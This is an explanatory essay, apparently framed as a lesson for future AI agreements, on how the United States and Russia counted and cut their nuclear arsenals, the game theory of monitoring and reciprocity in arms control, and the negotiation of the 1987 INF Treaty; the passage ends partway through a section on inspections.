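# How the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals after the Cold War, and what this suggests for agreements on AI

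## The arsenals at their peak and how warheads are counted

The United States and the Soviet Union began cutting their Cold War nuclear arsenals in the late 1980s, and the largest cuts came in the 1990s, after Russia had inherited the Soviet role. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists revises as new information appears, estimates that the world's nuclear warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The two governments made some of the cuts under treaties with inspections and others through unilateral steps that the rival matched. American money paid for part of the dismantling on former Soviet territory. Some agreements failed before they took effect, and the last treaty limits expired in February 2026. Rival states have reached no comparable agreement on artificial intelligence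 (AI), but the nuclear case offers more than fifty years of evidence on how two adversaries can limit a technology that each thinks vital to its security.

### Warheads and delivery vehicles

A warhead is the explosive nuclear device, and a delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to the target. Strategic weapons have the range to strike the rival's homeland. Both countries deliver them by intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), submarine-launched ballistic missile or heavy bomber. Non-strategic weapons, also called tactical weapons, have shorter ranges and are meant for use on a battlefield or within a region. Russia's include warheads for ships, aircraft, air-defence systems and army missiles, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most of the launchers for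 these weapons can also fire conventional warheads, so an analyst who sees a launcher in a satellite photograph cannot tell whether a nuclear warhead exists for it.

A long-range ballistic missile can carry several warheads. It releases them in space, and each falls through the atmosphere inside a protective shell called a re-entry vehicle. Missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) can send each warhead to a different target. Russia's SS-18 missile can carry up to ten warheads. Half of the 400 American Minuteman III missiles can carry up to three, though the air force now loads only one on each. The number of missiles is therefore a poor guide to the number of warheads, and this shaped the first agreements.

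### One force, five totals

Analysts sort a country's warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Reserve warheads are in central storage, and crews would have to prepare them before loading them. These two groups make up the military stockpile. Retired warheads have left the stockpile but stay largely intact until technicians dismantle them. The total inventory is the stockpile plus retired warheads.

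The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) also divides the stockpile into active and inactive warheads. Active warheads contain a bottle of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and has to be replenished as it decays. Inactive warheads are kept in a depot without tritium bottles. The department calls a warhead dismantled once technicians have reduced it to component parts, but the parts may be kept. The Pantex Plant in Texas stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

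The size of the American arsenal depends on which warheads are counted. The lowest figure, 1,419 warheads as of 1 March 2023, comes from the last American declaration under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited deployed strategic weapons (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023). *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the higher figures, which are estimates for early 2026. The force changed little between the two dates.

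| Definition | US warheads |
|---|---|
| Treaty count under New START (March 2023) | 1,419 |
| Strategic warheads on missiles and at bomber bases | about 1,670 |
| All deployed warheads | about 1,770 |
| Military stockpile | about 3,700 |
| Total inventory | about 5,042 |

The treaty count is low because of a counting rule, the rule by which a treaty assigns a number of warheads to each missile or bomber. For missiles, the parties to New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on board. For bombers they counted one warhead each, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so any number would have been somewhat artificial. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on missiles and usually about 50 deployed bombers, which gives 1,420 under the rule, almost exactly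 the declared figure. (The match is not independent proof of the estimate, since analysts used treaty declarations to work out the breakdown.)

Kristensen and colleagues drop the bomber rule and count the roughly 300 weapons stored at American bomber bases, because crews could load them quickly. That raises the total from 1,419 to 1,670. Adding about 100 non-strategic bombs at air bases in Europe gives 1,770 warheads, and adding another 1,930 in reserve gives 3,700. The total reaches 5,042 with the 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Officials who cite 1,419 and critics who cite 5,042 can both be right, because they are counting different sets of warheads.

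The same choice affects what counts as a reduction. Suppose a government takes 100 warheads off its missiles and puts them in storage. Its deployed total falls by 100, but its stockpile stays the same. If it later retires those warheads, its stockpile falls, but its total inventory stays the same. Only dismantling lowers the total inventory, and it can take a long time. American technicians needed about 15 years to dismantle 400 W84 warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that arms control agreements had traditionally ignored stored and non-strategic warheads and had not required any warheads to be destroyed.

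### The peak

The two arsenals peaked almost twenty years apart. The American stockpile was largest in 1967, at 31,255 warheads, according to the Department of Energy. There is no official series for the Soviet Union. Anne Pellegrino of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, cites an estimate of 40,159 for 1986, though outsiders know only that the total was about 40,000. By then the American stockpile had shrunk to 23,317.

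Those two numbers add up to about 63,500, well short of the world total of 70,300. Other nuclear powers' warheads account for part of the gap. Retired warheads account for another part, because the historical series counts them in the global total but not in the figures for each country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026). Both countries also built more warheads than they held at the peak, since they continually replaced old models. Kristensen and Norris calculate that states had built more than 125,000 warheads by 2013, 97 percent of them in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia.

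Fear of a surprise attack explains much of this build-up. Each government wanted enough weapons left after a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. A planner who expects an attack to destroy nine in ten warheads has to start with 10,000 to have 1,000 left. Each side also wanted more warheads as its target list grew, because every silo, airfield or command post the other built was another place to aim at. Kristensen and colleagues describe the American war plan of the Cold War as almost entirely nuclear and extremely large. MIRVs then made extra warheads cheaper to field, since one missile in one silo could threaten several targets.

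### The agreements of the 1970s

The first bilateral limits applied to launchers and did not reduce the number of warheads. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, usually called SALT I. The Interim Agreement capped both sides' ICBM and submarine missile forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Both governments promised not to build new ICBM silos or significantly enlarge existing ones. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

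Launchers were attractive partly because a state could count them from outside the other's territory. A State Department history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, records intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's land. As a result, the two sides relied on national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) likewise describes satellite imaging as a substitute for inspectors on the ground. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. Satellites could photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but they could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

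The next agreement dealt with MIRVs, though only in part. At Vladivostok in November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a framework that the Federation of American Scientists summarises: an equal ceiling of 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles for each side, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRV systems. The SALT II treaty, signed on 18 June 1979, contained finer limits, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists. Each side could have:

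- 1,320 launchers for MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, taken together;
- within that number, 1,200 launchers for MIRVed ballistic missiles;
- within those 1,200, 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs.

No ICBM was allowed to carry more than ten warheads. These limits were generous. At ten warheads each, 820 ICBMs would carry 8,200 warheads, not counting those on submarines and bombers. This is an upper bound, since many missiles carried fewer than ten.

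SALT II never entered into force. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* recounts. Both governments promised to observe its terms anyway. On 26 May 1986 President Ronald Reagan ended the American commitment, saying that the Soviet threat, not "a flawed SALT II Treaty", would guide future decisions on strategic forces.

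The number of warheads on long-range weapons rose throughout this period. Woolf (2023), a former nuclear weapons specialist at the US Congress's research service, writes in *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control* that the increase lasted into the mid-1980s as both sides put multiple warheads on many of their missiles. According to Woolf, each side came to deploy more than 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, and neither government explicitly sought to reduce those warheads in the first decade of bilateral arms control. The total American stockpile was shrinking at the same time, so its decline must have come from other categories. That decline started before the talks, with the United States shedding about 3,700 warheads between 1967 and the middle of 1969.

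### The fall and the arsenals of 2026

Most of the worldwide decline came in the 1990s. Official figures show that the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in September 1990 to 11,511 three years later. It then stayed between about 10,400 and 11,100 until 2002, and a second wave of retirements cut it from 10,027 in 2003 to 5,709 in 2007. Non-strategic weapons fell furthest, by more than 90 percent after September 1991. Dismantling lagged behind retirement, and the United States was still taking apart more than 1,000 warheads a year in 1994, 1995, 1996 and 1998.

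Officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements with the decline. Kristensen and colleagues reject this claim because the vast majority of the decline had happened by the end of the 1990s. Earlier treaties may have caused it, but it also coincided with the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, so timing alone can't establish the cause.

Nine countries had nuclear weapons in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda estimate their arsenals as follows, with a dash where the number is negligible or unknown.

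| Country | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
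| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The estimate of the American stockpile is based on an official count of 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Even for the United States, the number of retired warheads is less certain. The Department of Energy put it at about 2,000 in its 2024 release, and the table's figure of 1,342 implies that the United States has since dismantled warheads faster than the department reported for 2021 to 2023.

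Russia does not publish the size of its stockpile. In March 2026 the US military command responsible for nuclear forces disclosed an estimate of approximately 4,600 Russian warheads, the first such American disclosure in more than thirty years. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) considered that figure in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and estimated 4,400. They express little confidence in their count of 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which are part of that total and for which American intelligence had given a range of 1,000 to 2,000. Most of the apparent growth in Russia's stockpile since 2025, when the estimate was 4,309, reflects this reassessment and is not evidence of new warheads.

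The world's total inventory fell slightly during 2025, from 12,241 to 12,187, only because the United States and Russia continued to dismantle retired weapons. Estimated military stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads, partly because of the revision to the Russian figure and partly because China and other states expanded their arsenals. The United States dismantled just 69 warheads in 2023, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than retired ones are dismantled.

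## Why rivals keep arming, and what monitoring and reciprocity change

If the United States and the Soviet Union had each stopped at 5,000 warheads, they would have kept the same balance of power and saved the cost of the rest. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a puzzle. Arming is expensive, and two governments that can foresee the balance of power an arms race will produce could agree to that balance without paying for the race. Yet such agreements are rare in every period of history. Political scientists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to look for the reason.

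### The security dilemma and two games

Two governments can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes the dilemma as one in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended. The growing target lists of the Cold War are a later example.

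Jervis analyses the problem with two games in which each side chooses between restraint and arming. In the stag hunt, which comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to inform on the other. The games differ in how each side ranks the four possible outcomes.

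| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | second | best |
| It arms and the rival does not | best | second |
| Both arm | third | third |
| The rival arms and it does not | worst | worst |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains more by cheating a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives each side 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A side that cheats a cooperative rival gets 5, and the rival gets 0. If arming counts as cheating, it is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it brings 5 points instead of 3 against a restrained rival and 1 instead of 0 against an armed one. Both sides therefore arm and get 1 point each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

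In the stag hunt, a side prefers joint restraint even to successful cheating, so it arms only out of fear that its rival will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give such a side a payoff of 2 for joint restraint, 1 for arming alone, 0 if both arm and −1 if only the rival does. If it thinks the rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − 1 on average and arming is worth p, so restraint is better only if p is above one half. Two peaceful governments with these payoffs will therefore both arm if each thinks the other is only 40 percent likely to show restraint.

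Reassurance is enough to end the stalemate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a reassured side would still gain by cheating, and only the prospect of a penalty will hold it back. A government seldom knows how its rival ranks the outcomes, and Jervis adds that even a peaceful leader cannot bind successors. Monitoring helps in both games, because a government that expects to see its rival's preparations early has less need to arm in advance, and one that expects to be seen has less to gain from cheating.

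### How much detection a deal needs

Cheating is less attractive when the same rivals face each other repeatedly, because a side that cheats can lose the benefits of cooperation later. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how good monitoring has to be.

Suppose that a period of joint restraint is worth 3 to a side, a period of cheating 5 and a period of arms race 1. The side values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now. Its rival detects cheating with probability q, and detection ends the deal for good. Cheating for one period gains the side 2, since it gets 5 instead of 3. Detection then costs it 2 in every later period, since it gets 1 instead of 3. At d = 0.9, that stream of losses is worth 18 today. Compliance pays if q times 18 is at least 2, which means that q must be at least 0.11. The general condition is:

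d · q · (3 − 1) ≥ (1 − d) · (5 − 3)

An inspectorate that caught only one violation in nine could therefore still sustain this deal. The required detection rate, q, rises with the gain from cheating. If one period of cheating were worth 15, because it allowed a breakout that the rival could not quickly match, q would have to be at least 0.67.

If inspections lower the monitored side's payoff by 1 per period while the deal stands, for instance because inspectors learn military secrets, restraint is worth 2 and cheating 4. The gain from cheating is still 2, but the end of the deal lowers the payoff by only 1 per period, so q must be at least 0.22. Patience also matters, as the next table shows.

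| Value of d | Lowest q if inspection costs nothing | Lowest q if inspection costs 1 per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | no deal possible |

At d = 0.9, no deal is possible if the inspection cost is above about 1.8, even if the inspectors catch every violation. Above that level, the monitored side gets so little from the deal that the threat of ending it doesn't deter violations.

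### The transparency–security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm from inspection varies, because the information that inspectors gather changes how each side would fare in a conflict.

One state might arm and the other monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a settlement of the issues in dispute or takes a costly action that ends the game, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then invest in arms at a cost of k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. A success becomes visible at once. If the investment fails, the monitoring state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state has opened up. A deal without inspections can hold if:

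δ · [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · G − k

Here δ is the discount factor, equivalent to d above. S is the total value the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, and G is what the arming state would gain by succeeding, compared with its position after getting caught. The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the largest reward the monitoring state could offer and then withdraw. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

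Inspections raise τ and so make cheating less attractive. They may also reveal the weak points of a base or the true state of an army, which the monitoring state could use in an attack. If it learns enough, it will prefer attacking or arming to keeping its promises, and the other state, expecting this, will refuse to let the inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it sees. They derive three predictions:

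- If a state can detect cheating well enough from outside, with satellites and spies, the two sides will make a deal without inspections.
- If outside monitoring is too weak but inspections would expose few other secrets, they will make a deal with inspections.
- If outside monitoring is too weak and adequate inspections would expose too much, they will make no deal.

If inspections expose nothing of military value, the two sides can always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would do no better than if it had armed without a deal, so both sides prefer to save the money they would have spent on arms. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, since a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspection.

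The model also implies that a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove in an appendix that, without a deal, the arming state stays closed even though its rival already knows that it will arm, because openness would only weaken it in a conflict. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not check the programmes without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

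The treaties between the two world wars also fit the predictions. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build a battleship and could hardly hide one. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so outside observers could not tell compliance from cheating, and Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were. Coe and Vaynman attribute the SALT I agreement of 1972 to better satellites. A similar proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964, when neither side could reliably count the other's launchers from outside.

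The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a warhead, is made slowly in a small number of large plants, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting military bases. Turning that material into a weapon takes less space and time, and a state can pass off the work as conventional explosives testing. A ban on weaponisation would therefore require inspectors at many military sites. A state also has more to lose from inspections if it keeps more secrets near the restricted activity.

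A neutral monitor could in principle remove the problem by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations. They would also have to trust it to keep spies out, and the experience in Iraq gives governments reason to doubt that it would.

Coe and Vaynman's cases come from very different periods, and by their calculation the arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. But the evidence is mostly what officials said at the time, and an official who opposes a deal for other reasons can always cite the danger of spying. The 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles are a closer test, because negotiators changed the proposed inspections and then reached an agreement.

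### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

Rivals can also restrain each other without a formal agreement, by rewarding restraint and answering arming with arming. Axelrod studied this by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a larger tournament of 62 entries, according to Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, even though the entrants knew the earlier result. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it accumulates points by getting other programs to cooperate.

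The strategy does not require trust or communication. Axelrod's example is the trench warfare of the First World War, in which small units on opposite sides often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. The units stayed in place for long periods, so each could retaliate against the men who had broken the understanding. The next encounter has to matter enough to make cheating unprofitable, a condition Axelrod calls the shadow of the future. The players must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would cheat in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier round. Axelrod thought that the United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions and could control their arms race tacitly.

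He added that arms control agreements are stable only if violations can be detected soon enough. Quick detection shortens the time until the next move, which has the same effect as a higher d in the example above. It also keeps the necessary response small, whereas a government that lets violations pile up may need a response so large that it causes new trouble. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, also links the prospects for cooperation to a state's ability to tell cooperation from defection.

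A mistake about the rival's move can therefore undo the arrangement. Suppose two states, A and B, are playing tit-for-tat and both showing restraint. In period 5, B's analysts wrongly report that A has armed.

| Period | A | B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | restraint, misread as arming | restraint | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | restraint | arms | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | arms | restraint | 5 | 0 |
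| 8 | restraint | arms | 0 | 5 |

Each state is now punishing the other for the last punishment, and they keep taking turns arming until another error interrupts the cycle. Both average 2.5 per period instead of 3. Another false alarm can make things worse by causing both to arm at once, after which each copies the other indefinitely. If errors in both directions keep occurring at random, the two states will spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes over the long run and average 2.25 per period.

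Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss three remedies for random errors. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished. The cycle in the table ends the first time either side forgives. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. This works well for an unauthorised or accidental violation but less well for a false report, because the accused state does not think it did anything wrong. The third strategy, Pavlov, switches its choice whenever the last payoff was low. After the false alarm in period 5, B would arm in period 6, both would arm in period 7, and both would return to restraint in period 8. Each remedy has a drawback. Generosity, for example, gives a rival more reason to cheat if it knows it will sometimes be forgiven.

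False alarms also weaken deals that end at the first detected violation. Coe and Vaynman leave them out of their main model but note that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain. In the numerical example with d = 0.9, if monitors wrongly accuse a compliant side in 5 percent of periods, the chance that cheating ends the deal must be at least 0.21, almost double the earlier figure, because a side that may lose the deal anyway has less reason to comply.

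### How a first concession can work

Two tit-for-tat players that are already arming will keep arming, since each copies the other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a limited conciliatory step as part of a deliberate policy, invites the rival to respond in its own way, and then takes the step. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, the government keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at once. President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he made a conciliatory opening to the Soviet Union in 1963.

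Small, reversible steps are safe, but they may not convince a rival, because an aggressive government could also take them safely to put that rival off guard. Kydd (2000) argues that a concession reassures only if it requires a sacrifice, and that it works if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Any state that reduces its forces risks being exploited, but an aggressive state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, so it will stop imitating a peaceful state once the sacrifice is large enough.

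Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory with a two-round game. In the second round, a peaceful player earns $1 if both players cooperate and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player, these two amounts are reversed. Both types earn 33 cents if neither player cooperates and nothing if their partner exploits them. The first-round payoffs are the same amounts multiplied by a factor that sets the stakes.

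Suppose that each player has a one-in-three chance of being peaceful. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round to deceive its partner gives up 33 cents times the first-round stakes. It can expect to gain about 22 cents times the second-round stakes by exploiting the partner later, so deception loses money on average once the first-round stakes exceed two-thirds of the second-round stakes. A peaceful player who cooperates in the first round loses an average of about 11 cents times the first-round stakes and can expect to gain about 22 cents times the second-round stakes later. It will therefore cooperate until the first-round stakes reach twice the second-round stakes. Between these two limits, only peaceful players cooperate in the first round, so cooperating proves that a player is peaceful.

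Kydd's theory implies that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, but it can be very narrow. If there is only a one in ten chance that the other side is peaceful, the same arithmetic gives first-round stakes between 20% and 25% of those in the second round. A government that misjudges the size of its concession even slightly will offer either too little to convince the other side or more than it can safely risk.

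Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and found that the mechanism worked, but weakly. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest, so cooperation was better evidence of peaceful intent at higher stakes. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, but even there they ended up in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time when initial trust was low. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from governments. The players also knew the payoffs and the exact odds of facing a hostile partner, and no government has that information about a rival.

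### Objections to the models

In all these games a state is a single player with one set of preferences, but real governments contain people who want different things. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially hard if a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes a long tradition of viewing such groups as a cause of war and valuing arms control chiefly as a way to weaken them. Vaynman has separately linked arms control to domestic political volatility. Even the trench truces show the limits of treating each side as a single player, since the soldiers who cooperated with the enemy were disobeying their high commands. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition usually depends on the trade-off. Hawks can block a treaty because its inspections are too weak, and the inspections are weak because stronger ones would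 expose too much. This plausibly explains disputes over verification, but not opposition from an official or contractor who wants the weapons regardless.

The payoffs are also unknown, because nobody can observe how much a government values a period of restraint. A small change in how governments rank the outcomes turns one game into another. If both sides consider an unrestrained arms race even worse than being exploited, the game becomes Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not back down, and a government that talks about the dangers of an arms race may invite pressure from its rival. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The models are more useful for showing which conditions make a deal easier than for predicting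 whether two given governments will reach one.

Rivals may care about their lead over each other as well as their own payoff, which makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose a side in the numerical example values each point of lead as much as a point of its own payoff. Cheating, which leaves the rival with nothing, is then worth 10 instead of 5, and at d = 0.9 the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 0.11 to 0.39. If the side cares only about its lead, no detection probability is high enough. Restraint and an arms race both leave the two sides level, so ending the deal doesn't punish the cheater.

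Governments bargain for relative position, but this does not rule out agreement. Maurer points out that the United States and Britain used the naval treaties between the world wars to hold Japan to six-tenths of their own strength. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide a fixed set of disputed issues, so one side's gain is the other's loss, but they can still make a deal because both save the cost of arming or fighting. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. A rival will accept an unequal limit only if it expects to do no better without one.

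## The INF Treaty of 1987: the first inspected elimination of missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two superpowers agreed to scrap every ground-launched missile they had with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while the other side's inspectors watched. Satellites had been enough to check the SALT limits, but most of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty travelled on trucks, so the two governments needed inspectors on the ground and had to agree on how much those inspectors could see.

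### The SS-20 and the zero option

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and three MIRVs. It could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. Governments in NATO, the Western military alliance, worried that Soviet leaders might come to doubt that the United States would use its strategic forces to defend Europe, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers made the "dual-track decision". They planned to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) while offering talks on limiting both sides' forces. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff's view that each side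 took steps for its own security that the other saw as a threat, as in the security dilemma that Jervis described.

On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which neither side would have any intermediate-range missiles. The United States had not yet deployed any, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap existing missiles in return for the United States cancelling a planned deployment. Soviet negotiators refused. They wanted to keep enough SS-20s to match British and French nuclear forces, and they wanted no American missiles in Europe. They also rejected a 1983 American offer to accept any equal limit between zero and 572 warheads.

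The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving. Talks resumed in March 1985, and by the end of that month the United States had 118 missiles operational in Europe. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits the eventual Soviet acceptance of the zero option mainly to American persistence and allied unity. The agency was judging its own government's work, but the order of events gives its view some support, because the Soviet Union had little reason to make concessions for the removal of American missiles before any had arrived.

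### Why the Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and agreed in principle to keep only 100 intermediate-range warheads each. But Gorbachev would sign only as part of a package that also covered strategic weapons and Reagan's plans for missile defence. Soviet documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show how he came to drop that condition four months later. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum in favour of "untying the package". Yakovlev argued that the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan and that hardliners were running the administration. He thought only a major new Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He added that it would repair some of the damage the Soviet Union was about to do to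 its image in Europe by resuming nuclear tests. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, agreed the next day.

Gorbachev made another large concession in April, when he met Secretary of State George Shultz in Moscow. Shultz wanted the treaty to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new SS-23. Soviet officials gave its range as only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. Shultz insisted that the United States have the right to as many of these missiles as the Soviet Union kept. If Gorbachev had kept the SS-23, he might therefore have faced a new American force of the same size. He offered to eliminate the whole category, and his generals criticised him heavily for it.

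The final numbers were as follows.

| Missile | Owner | Range class | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | intermediate | 654 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | intermediate | 155 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile (never deployed) | Soviet Union | intermediate | 80 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | shorter | 718 |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | shorter | 239 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | intermediate | 443 |
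| Pershing II | United States | intermediate | 234 |
| Pershing IA | United States | shorter | 169 |

At three warheads per SS-20 and one per other missile, the Soviet missiles could have carried about 3,150 warheads and the American ones 846, so the cuts were even less equal in warheads than in missiles. But the American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach the United States. The Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, despite its anger over the SS-23. Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, acknowledged the asymmetry in August 1987, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987), and added that the Soviet Union could use a new ICBM, the SS-25, to cover the SS-20's targets in Europe. Gorbachev also hoped that the treaty would lead quickly to a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons. He told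 the Politburo in July that even disproportionate cuts were justified if they cleared Europe of nuclear weapons.

The INF Treaty did not by itself reduce either country's total inventory of nuclear warheads, because neither side had to destroy any. Crews removed the warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, and Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling the warheads. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, expected NATO to keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the missiles were gone.

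### The United States retreats on inspections

Before Gorbachev, Soviet governments had consistently rejected the strict verification that American negotiators demanded. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. To the Americans' surprise, the Soviet Union accepted, and in April Gorbachev offered Shultz a verification system that went further than the United States was prepared to go.

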